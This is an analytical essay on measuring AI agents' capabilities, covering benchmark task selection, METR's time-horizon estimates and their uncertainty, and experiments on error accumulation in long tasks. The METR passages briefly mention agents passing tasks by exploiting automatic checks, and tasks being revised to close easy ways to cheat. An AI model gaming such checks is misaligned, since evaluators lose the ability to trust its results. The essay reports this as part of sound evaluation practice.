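The average somewhat overstates the rule's advantage because of SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark. Only four of its 65 tasks fell in the middle range, and four random tasks ranked agents very poorly. Across the other seven benchmarks, the averages are 0.94 for the middle tasks and 0.88 for random ones. Both scored 0.98 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which had by far the most agents. Among the seven, the gain was largest on CoreBench Hard, where agents try to reproduce research results. The middle tasks scored 0.90 there and random ones 0.78.

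A subset of mid-difficulty tasks is a poor guide to an agent's overall success rate. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing a fifth of the tasks from ten agent benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, tasks with past success rates closest to 50% gave a median error of 12.6 percentage points, against 3.3 for random tasks. Tasks chosen this way did worse than random ones on eight of the ten benchmarks. The median agent passes 73% of SWE-bench Verified, so tasks that only half of all agents pass are harder than average, and an agent's raw score on them will usually be too low. They can still rank the agents correctly, so this finding doesn't contradict Ndzomga's result.

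Asgari and colleagues got better estimates by choosing varied tasks. Their most accurate method on five benchmarks sorted tasks into categories by features such as code repository, type of task and length of description, then took one task from each category in turn. It cut the median error on SWE-bench Verified to 1.8 points.

Hard tasks were best for finding failures. When the evaluator ran the SWE-bench Verified tasks that a language model had rated hardest, 53.0% of them produced a failure, compared with 27.4% of randomly chosen tasks. That helps a developer who wants failures to study, but Asgari and colleagues did not sort the failures by cause, so the hard tasks may have produced more failures of the same kinds rather than new kinds.

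*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies an agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of monthly users. Its developers rerun a 519-question benchmark as they change the agent, and each run takes about three hours. The study used 287 earlier runs for calibration and 287 later ones for testing. The table gives the average error in the estimated success rate, in percentage points.

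| Questions run | Random | Spread over difficulties | Adaptive, one ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.48 | 7.57 | 10.94 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

The adaptive method picks questions that the current version of the agent has about an even chance of passing. The success rate on these questions may differ from the rate on the whole benchmark, so She and Lin used the item response model to predict the results of the questions they skipped, and added these predictions to the observed results.

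Even with this correction, adaptive testing that treated all the agent's skills as a single ability did worse than random selection on short tests. A version that measured several abilities beat random selection at every test length. With 200 questions, its error was 1.03 points, and random selection would have needed roughly 330 questions to do as well. This suggests that the first version did poorly partly because it assumed a single ability.

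She and Lin nevertheless used the fixed subset with a spread of difficulties. It is simpler to run, its questions can run in parallel, and developers can compare results question by question. It also worked without recalibration on 299 runs from five other families of agents, where 200 questions gave an error of 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for 200 random questions.

These are versions of one product on one company's benchmark. *Agent psychometrics* (April 2026) tested adaptive selection on more varied agents, holding out 30 combinations of model and harness on SWE-bench Verified. It based each agent's initial ability estimate on the results of the same model and the same harness in other combinations. This estimate, made before the agent attempted any tasks, was as accurate as the estimate random selection reached after about 10 tasks. By about 40 tasks, the methods were equally accurate.

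### Estimating difficulty before any agent runs

All these methods need past results to tell which tasks are hard, which new tasks don't have. For four coding benchmarks, *Agent psychometrics* tries to predict how hard a task is without past results for that task. A language model grades each task on 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge it requires, and another model turns the task's text into a list of numbers. A linear regression then learns to predict difficulty from both, using tasks that agents have already attempted.

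The study hid a fifth of the tasks at a time and predicted which agents would pass them. It scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The baseline in the table uses only each agent's average success rate, and the last column shows results for an item response model fitted with the hidden results included.

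| Benchmark | Agent's average only | With predicted difficulty | With results already seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

Predicted difficulty closes about half of the gap on SWE-bench Verified and 30% to 41% of it on the other benchmarks. Some of the information that helps predict difficulty is not in the instruction the agent receives. On SWE-bench Verified, grades based on the problem statement alone gave an AUC of 0.786, which rose to 0.845 when the grader also saw the reference solution, the tests and the state of the code. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the extra material made almost no difference.

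Predictions for a new benchmark were less accurate. After training on the other three benchmarks, the best version scored 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 0.571 for the baseline and 0.913 for the model that had access to the results. A designer could use such predictions to sort draft tasks and drop those that look far too easy or too hard. Finding tasks that an agent solves about half the time still requires trial runs, and Ndzomga estimates that five to ten agents are enough for a usable first estimate of each task's success rate.

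The predictions also don't show what makes a task hard. Complicated repositories may cause failures, or they may be more common in tasks that are hard for other reasons. *Agent psychometrics* proposes testing this by building versions of a task that differ in only one respect.

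## What happened when METR added longer tasks to its suite?

The experiments in the previous section chose among existing tasks. In January 2026, METR instead enlarged its task suite by a third, more than doubled the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours, and measured many of the same models again. Comparing the results before and after shows how much adding longer tasks improves the measurement of an agent.

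### How METR turns results into hours

METR's suite consists mainly of self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with an automatic check. Most come from a collection called HCAST. Another 66 are very short, and five are research engineering problems from RE-Bench. The tasks are grouped into about 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks.

To find a task's human time, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours. If nobody attempted the task or nobody finished it, a researcher estimates the time. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of tasks have such estimates. METR thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people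 it hires know much less about the task than professionals who do similar work every day.

An agent attempts each task about six to eight times. METR reviews runs in which the agent may have passed by exploiting the check, and then fits a curve to the results. As METR explains in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), the chance p that an agent completes a task with human time t is

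p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

This is the item response curve with log h as the agent's ability and log t as the task's difficulty. But METR assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, instead of estimating it from agents' results. It also fits a separate slope β for each agent, whereas the item response models described earlier give each task its own slope.

When t equals h, the agent has a 50% chance of success, so h is its 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is much shorter than h when β is small. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. This implies a β of about 0.6, so each doubling of task length cut its odds of success by about a third.

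Each task has a weight of one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts four times as much as a task with no relatives, instead of 16 times. METR calculates the confidence interval with a bootstrap, which estimates how much the horizon would vary with a different choice of tasks. It draws families at random from the suite, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks, and refits the curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the horizons form the interval. The procedure treats human times as exact, so the interval leaves out any error in them.

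### The January 2026 revision

METR added 73 tasks to the original 170, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. Tasks of eight hours or more increased from 14 to 31, and shorter tasks from 156 to 197. The revision therefore partly expanded the suite uniformly, but it increased the number of long tasks by a much larger proportion.

METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table shows six of them and gives each interval's width as its upper bound divided by its lower bound.

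| Model | Horizon before (minutes) | Horizon after (minutes) | Interval ratio before | Interval ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 11.5 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.7 |

The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model, gained by far the most precision. Its upper bound fell from 21 hours to 12, and its lower bound rose from just under two hours to almost three. Having 58 more tasks seems to have made hardly any difference to the precision of the estimates for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

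But METR changed its software at the same time, from Vivaria, which it had built itself, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. METR also ran five models on the old tasks with both systems. Claude Opus 4.5's interval ratio was 12.4 with Vivaria and 11.9 with Inspect, so the new software cannot explain the ratio's fall to 4.3.

For Claude Sonnet 3.7, the switch from Vivaria to Inspect hid the improvement from the new tasks. On the old tasks, the switch raised the model's interval ratio from 3.2 to 4.2, and the new tasks then brought it back down.

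Four models have results on both suites with Inspect, so their comparison is cleaner. If METR had added 34% more tasks with the same mix of lengths, the logarithm of each ratio should have shrunk by about 14% under the usual square-root rule. The middle column shows the ratios that would have resulted.

| Model | Old tasks | Expected with 34% more of the same | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.4 | 3.6 | about 3.3 |
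| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| o3 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.9 | 8.5 | 4.3 |

Claude Sonnet 3.7's interval narrowed about as much as it would have if METR had added tasks in the same mix as before, while Claude Opus 4.5's narrowed far more. GPT-4o's result was similar to Claude Sonnet 3.7's, but its ratio is approximate because METR reports its new bounds only in whole minutes. With the old mix, METR would have needed about 490 tasks to narrow Claude Opus 4.5's interval as much. This fits the information argument, which holds that a task gives the most information about agents whose ability is near its difficulty.

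GPT-5 has no comparison that holds the software constant. Its horizon also rose by 55%, which moved it closer to the suite's longest tasks, where there are fewer tasks. That may have cancelled out the benefit of the added tasks.

Four models is a small sample, and besides adding long tasks, METR removed or revised tasks with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. Only 102 of the 228 tasks in the new suite are unchanged from the old one. Repairing a faulty task can make it better at distinguishing strong agents from weak ones, so repairs may explain some of the added precision.

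The human completion times are a bigger worry. People had completed six of the 14 long tasks in the old suite under timed conditions, but only five of the 31 in the new one. The other times are researchers' estimates, which the bootstrap treats as measurements.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tried to include this uncertainty and found that the confidence intervals widened by 14%. Most of Claude Opus 4.5's gain would remain after an adjustment of that size. But the adjustment only covers errors that vary from task to task, which partly cancel out. If METR's human times were all too long or all too short by the typical difference between two people's times, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

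The revision also raised the estimated horizons of strong models and lowered those of the two versions of GPT-4 by 57% and 35%. As a result, the doubling time for the best models' horizons, counting only models since 2023, fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11% on the new suite, which counts against the claim that varying task complexity reveals hidden weaknesses. If the longer tasks had exposed a weakness that shorter ones hid, strong models should have done worse than the old curve predicted, and their horizons should have fallen. A horizon summarises success on the whole suite, so there could still be particular failures on long tasks, but METR's January results do not show any.

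### The suite runs out again

The added precision for the most capable models lasted a few weeks. METR published its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is 12.5 times the lower, a wider interval than Claude Opus 4.5 had before the revision. Cotra, who works at METR, described the suite as nearly saturated and said she did not take the specific figure of 12 hours literally.

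None of the tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and the fitted curve gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 37% chance of success at that length. The suite therefore has no tasks long enough that the agent nearly always fails. When most of the evidence lies on one side of the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, the estimate of that length depends heavily on the slope of the curve, which very easy tasks can change.

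In a March note, METR replaced every failure in Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with a success. Oddly, this lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine, but it nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

This happens because the fitting method heavily penalises confident predictions that turn out wrong. A steep curve might predict that an agent fails one in several hundred one-minute tasks. If the agent actually fails a few of them, perhaps through carelessness, the best fit is a shallower curve that predicts more failures on short tasks. A shallower curve also declines more slowly among the long tasks, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. With the failures on short tasks removed, the curve can be steep again and crosses 50% at nine hours.

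METR had mistakenly made this problem worse by penalizing steep slopes in its software until 3 March 2026. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The note also tests other reasonable choices. One of these, giving every agent the same slope, predicted results on held-out families better than METR's standard method. The table shows how several of these choices change the result for Claude Opus 4.6. I calculated the same-slope figure from METR's noise-adjusted result.

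| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard fit | 12 h |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passes | 9 h |
| Same slope for every agent | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

All of these values fall within the published interval, though the last is right at its lower end.

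A few tasks can determine a model's measured time horizon. METR has published 34 of its 228 tasks, and leaving them out cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, while most other models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. The difference came almost entirely from RE-Bench. On four of its five tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 0% to 50% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 86% to 100%.

Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. In RE-Bench tasks, the agent has to optimise something, and Claude Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at that. If METR had included several long tasks of another kind instead, the model might have had a horizon of seven hours.

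The noise adjustment accounts for errors in human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times therefore probably include many overestimates, which inflate the horizons of the strongest agents. To estimate by how much, METR added more noise to the human times, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The method is rough, because adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

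One correction raises the horizons. METR averages only the times of people who succeeded at a task, and those who failed might have needed much longer. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single model's horizon. The doubling time could also change if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, but this possible bias remains untested.

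On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page and warned that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

### Tasks of equal length are not equally hard

More attempts at the same long tasks would not have helped much. GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed another third, so a second attempt usually has the same result as the first. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In their data, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the time a task takes humans fully determined the chance of success.

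The design effect from earlier gives a rough estimate of how much information repeated attempts provide. Suppose GPT-5 had a 50% chance of succeeding on each task in the remaining third. Two thirds of the variance in results would then lie between tasks, and six attempts at one task would be worth about 1.4 independent results. At that rate, 84 runs on 14 long tasks would be worth about 19. METR needed new tasks, and even new tasks of the same length could have been informative, because tasks that take people equally long differ so much in difficulty for agents.

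Nguyen and Fithian also tested whether difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They replaced the line with a spline, a flexible curve whose slope could vary with task length but whose shape was the same for every model. A second version also estimated each task's own difficulty and allowed for similarities within task families and between repeated attempts.

The re-analysis held out a fifth of the task families at a time and predicted the results on them. Both versions had lower average errors than a straight line with a shared slope on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, the range where difficulty barely rises with the time humans need. The curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the re-analysis does little to settle how long Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was.

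The re-analysis also estimated each model's ability without converting it into hours. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons more closely (R² = 0.996) than the spline's horizons did. METR's figures may therefore work well as a general score of ability even where the conversion into human hours is inaccurate.

That translation is least certain for tasks longer than a day. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for the relationship to stay roughly straight there. If difficulty levelled off between one day and one week, a model could move from a one-day horizon to a one-week horizon with only a small gain in ability. If difficulty rose steeply instead, a large gain might barely move the horizon.

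### Longer and more open-ended tasks in November

METR moved into this range on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's evaluations of public models on abilities that matter for AI research. The full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

METR's update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Faisal (2026), citing The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly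 every 3.6 months.

A work week of 40 hours is two and a half times the limit that METR set for reliable measurements in May, and longer than any task in the January suite. Without longer tasks, METR could only have estimated a horizon of that length by extrapolating. The new measurements still depend on estimates of how long people take, and timing people on week-long tasks is expensive, so the problems with the long tasks in the January suite probably remain.

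The open-ended tasks revealed a different limit. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models are also improving at designing evaluations. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with Faisal's summary that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work. It also seems to conflict with the finding that none of the evaluations was useful, unless an evaluation can clear METR's bar without being good enough for its staff to want to use.

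METR had seen signs of this gap in earlier work. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when the scoring considered the whole result instead of an automatic check. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite.

One likely cause is how the models are trained. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when software can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm.

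The clearest weakness in METR's results is the gap in judgment, which METR found by changing the kind of work and the way it judged success, not by making tasks longer. An evaluator could keep adding longer programming tasks with automatic checks and never find out whether an agent can design a useful evaluation. Because METR changed the work and the scoring together, the gap is harder to interpret, and some of it may come from stricter scoring.

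Human scoring is also slow, which limits how many such tasks METR can run. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

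## What happens when every step stays easy and only their number grows?

METR's long tasks differ from its short ones in much more than length, so lower success on the long ones could have several causes. Researchers can isolate length by building an artificial task that repeats one simple step any number of times. Most of these experiments test a language model that answers in text, without tools, so they measure only one of the abilities an agent needs.

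### A running sum

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, distinguish planning (deciding what steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). To test execution alone, they give a model a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and replies with the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the right answers are 88 and then 57. The model needs no knowledge beyond the dictionary, and it doesn't have to plan because each word determines which number to add next.

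The experiment measures success in two ways. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistakes so far. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the model correctly adds the latest number to its own previous total, even if that total is wrong. If a model makes one early mistake and then adds correctly, the run counts against task accuracy from then on, but against turn accuracy only at the turn with the mistake.

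Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them reason before answering. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though the small models had all the knowledge the task requires.

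### Small gains in accuracy, large gains in length

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing H steps is then p^H. Setting this equal to a success rate s and taking logarithms gives the length at which success falls to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

When the accuracy per step, p, is close to 1, the number of steps H that a model can complete with a 50% success rate is roughly 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate per step doubles H. A model with 99% accuracy per step reaches 69 steps, one with 99.5% reaches 138, and one with 99.9% reaches 693.

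With single-step tasks, an evaluator would need about 2,400 tasks per model before the expected difference between 99% and 99.5% step accuracy reached two standard errors. With 100-step tasks, the two models would score about 37% and 61%, and about 33 tasks per model would be enough. But those 33 tasks contain 3,300 steps, which is more than the 2,400 steps in the single-step test. If step accuracy were constant, many short tasks would reveal as much as a few long ones.

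Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a reasoning model can add in a single turn while getting the total right at least 80% of the time. The first column of figures in the table gives their results, and the other columns follow from the formula, assuming a constant error rate.

| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied errors per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 432 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
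| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 | 99.9% | 96% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 | 99.5% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 | 98.2% | 45% |

These models would look almost the same on ten-step tasks but clearly different on 432-step tasks. Even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add more than six numbers in one turn without writing out any reasoning.

A model could in principle add a list of numbers in parallel, so the single-turn test may not force it to add them one at a time. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel, and found a similar pattern.

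### Mistakes that cause more mistakes

Step accuracy fell over successive turns in the multi-turn experiment. This might have been because the conversation became harder to use as it grew, or because the model's own earlier mistakes led it to make more.

To separate the effect of a conversation's length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history had no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect, but the smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length does some harm. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell in the large models too. Length cannot explain this drop, because the number of turns was the same each time. Sinha and colleagues call the effect self-conditioning,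 and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will continue a history of errors with another error.

No number of single-step tests could reveal this, because a single step has no history. Tests of the separate skills would also miss it. The models looked up numbers and added pairs of numbers almost perfectly, even over long runs. But they slowly got worse when they had to keep a running total of numbers they were given directly, and did worse still when they also had to look the numbers up. A horizon residual is the amount by which success on the whole task falls short of what success on the parts predicts. For these models, the running-sum results are good evidence for the diagnostic claim.

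With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. This may be because of their training, or because the software deletes their reasoning from earlier turns, which leaves them less to copy. Prompting an ordinary model to think step by step did not stop earlier errors from lowering its accuracy.

*Contextual Drag* (2026) suggests that the problem may not be solved. Its experiments put failed attempts at a problem into the context of 11 reasoning models, and the models' new answers resembled the failed ones. Even the strongest models got worse, though by less than the others, and labelling the attempt as incorrect generally did not stop models from repeating similar errors. The two experiments may disagree because a failed attempt contains a whole line of reasoning to imitate, whereas a wrong total is only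 a number.

Whole-task success can drop sharply even if the error rate rises slowly. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models the error rate at step d as a baseline plus an amount proportional to d. For example, if the baseline is 0.1% and the rate grows by 0.01 percentage points per step, success would be about 54% at 100 steps and 11% at 200, compared with 90% and 82% if the rate stayed at 0.1%.

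### Does each step really stay the same?

A step can get harder over hundreds of repetitions even if its instruction stays the same. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) scored three parts of a 400-step bookkeeping task separately. For each record, Qwen3-8B had to write how many records it had processed, do a small sum, and say whether it had seen the record's code before. It never got the count wrong in 8,000 steps, and its sums stayed about equally accurate throughout. But its error rate at recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the task to 1.1% in the second.

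Much of that rise came from harder questions. Late in the task, some codes had last appeared 150 or 300 records earlier, a gap that is impossible near the start. When codes had last appeared 5 or 40 records earlier, the model missed no more repeats in the second half than in the first. It also wrongly flagged 39 new codes as repeats in the second half, when it had more codes to remember, up from one in the first.

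The model's count was reliable but easy to disturb. Inserting irrelevant text before each record made the count go wrong in all 20 runs. When Serval replaced one count in the history with a number 10 too high, the model continued from the wrong number every time. Adding a reminder of the true count before each message corrected the error within two steps, so a harness that tracks such values could prevent this failure.

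### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

The running sum was partly a response to an argument about puzzles. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models four puzzles that can grow while their rules stay the same. One was Tower of Hanoi, which involves moving a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. They reported that every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some puzzle size, which was around eight disks in Tower of Hanoi. Near that size, the models began to write less reasoning, though they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm did not help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to reason.

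Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiment in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that the model Claude Opus largely wrote. In a second puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution when there are six or more pairs and the boat holds only three people, so the models scored zero on versions that had no correct answer. Lawsen also argued that models stopped listing moves because the answers were getting too long. When asked instead for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models succeeded at a very high rate, although Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise estimate.

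The objection about River Crossing is correct, and Apple's revised paper considers only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. But most of the models had already failed at three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Output limits explain less than Lawsen first thought. His corrected calculation puts the limit at 12 or 13 disks, but most models failed before nine. Shojaee and colleagues add that the first wrong move in the eight-disk puzzle was around move 40 of 255, long before output space ran out.

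Writing a program shows that a model can specify the algorithm, but not that it can carry out 255 moves without an error. Program writing may be the more useful test for agents, since an agent with a terminal would write the program and run it.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In Tower of Hanoi, the model began to fail at about eight disks, even when it was asked for only a few moves at a time so that output limits could not matter. In River Crossing, the number of pairs was a poor guide to difficulty. The model reliably moved 100 pairs in a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves, but had far more trouble with five pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

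A model's success rate can collapse even if its accuracy per move stays constant, so a sudden collapse does not by itself show that the model cannot reason. In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model with 99.9% accuracy per move would solve the puzzle 77% of the time with eight disks, 36% with ten and 2% with twelve. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) found abrupt drops in nine puzzles when testing models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, they treat such drops as a sign of shallow pattern matching, but an accumulation of small errors could produce a similar curve.

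A constant error rate per move does not fit Apple's own results, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, which takes 31 moves. If "nearly perfect" means it solved 95% of these puzzles, it got at least 99.8% of moves right. At that rate, it would make a mistake in the first 40 moves of a larger puzzle only about 6% of the time, yet with eight disks it typically went wrong around move 40. It also made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. Something about the larger puzzles made even the early moves harder for the model.

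Later systems got much further by changing how the model works through the puzzle. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves. The system split the job into single moves and had models vote on each one.

Voting only works if the model usually gets each move right. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tried the same approach on Checker Jumping, another of Apple's puzzles, in which two rows of pieces swap places, and included the winning strategy in the prompt. Most moves caused almost no errors, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few specific moves wrong more than half the time, which more votes cannot fix.

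With voting, GPT-5.2 solved 20% of puzzles with 13 pieces on each side, 100% with 14 and 96% with 16. The longer puzzles were easier, presumably because they did not include the moves that are hard for GPT-5.2. Which moves were hard also differed between models. When Pushkin and Abbé let GPT-5.2 look several moves ahead wherever its votes disagreed, it solved 80% of puzzles with 17 pieces on each side, which take 323 moves.

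### Thousands of records in one document

*Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026) tests models on tasks closer to clerical work. The model reads a long document, changes every record in a simple way and writes out the full result. The tasks are arithmetic, sorting identifiers, looking up words and transforming a table. Input and output together range from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and a document can contain thousands of records.

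Seven open-weight models completed the whole test. The share of records they got exactly right fell by an average of 62.8%, in relative terms, between the shortest and longest documents. That share fell from 0.909 to 0.554 for the best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, and from 0.883 to 0.441 for Qwen3.5-122B. The gap between these two widened from less than 3 percentage points on the shortest documents to 11 on the longest, so length did help to tell them apart.

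Harder work on each record also reduced accuracy. Going from the easiest to the hardest version, such as sorting 16 identifiers instead of two, lowered it by 39.9%, and changing the input format lowered it by 36.5%. In the longest documents, DeepSeek got 96.1% of arithmetic records right but only 26.2% of the table entries. An evaluator can predict little about a model's performance from length without also knowing what each step involves.

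Removing the record numbers cut accuracy on sorting and lookup by about two thirds in the longest documents. The scoring exaggerates this loss, because without numbers the checker matches lines by position, and one skipped line can cause all the later ones to be marked wrong. But the models also often produced a correctly sorted list of the wrong identifiers, so they seem to have sorted correctly but lost track of their position in the document.

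Even here, some steps got harder. In one version of the table job, the number of words to choose from grows with the document. At the hardest level, it rises from 19 of each kind to 125. Some of the decline may therefore come from harder lookups.

DeepSeek completed 41 of the 240 longest documents without a mistake. A model that got each record right 99% of the time, independently, would complete only about one in 23,000 documents of 1,000 records without a mistake. DeepSeek's errors must therefore be concentrated in certain documents, partly because some jobs and formats were much harder than others.

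Willette and colleagues told the models not to think and turned reasoning off or as low as possible. Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning makes a large difference on long tasks, so these scores probably understate what the same models can do. The comparison excludes closed models because they often refused the task or stopped early in trial runs.

### The same task in a bigger office

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) gives agents 15 tasks that use simulated services such as email, calendars and online shops, and enlarges the environment while keeping each task fixed. In one task, the agent collects all final exam dates from a course website and emails, then enters them in a spreadsheet. The instruction stays the same while the number of courses and messages grows. Zeng and colleagues measure the environment's size by how much text the agent would need to read, from 8,000 to 256,000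 tokens. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | 8K | 32K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 40.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 7 points higher than GPT-5.2 in the smallest environment and 28 points lower at 128K. Each score comes from 75 runs, with five versions of each task, so the first difference could easily be chance. The second is more than four standard errors, though similarities between versions of the same task would lower that number somewhat. An evaluator who added only more small environments would not have seen the 28-point gap.

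Zeng and colleagues also saw kinds of failure in larger environments that they rarely saw in small ones. One agent, asked to find every product in a shop that matched certain criteria, fetched the first page of 100 products, found no matches and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. A small shop's products would have fitted on one page, so the agent could not have made this mistake there. Another agent read a machine's vibration value as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46.

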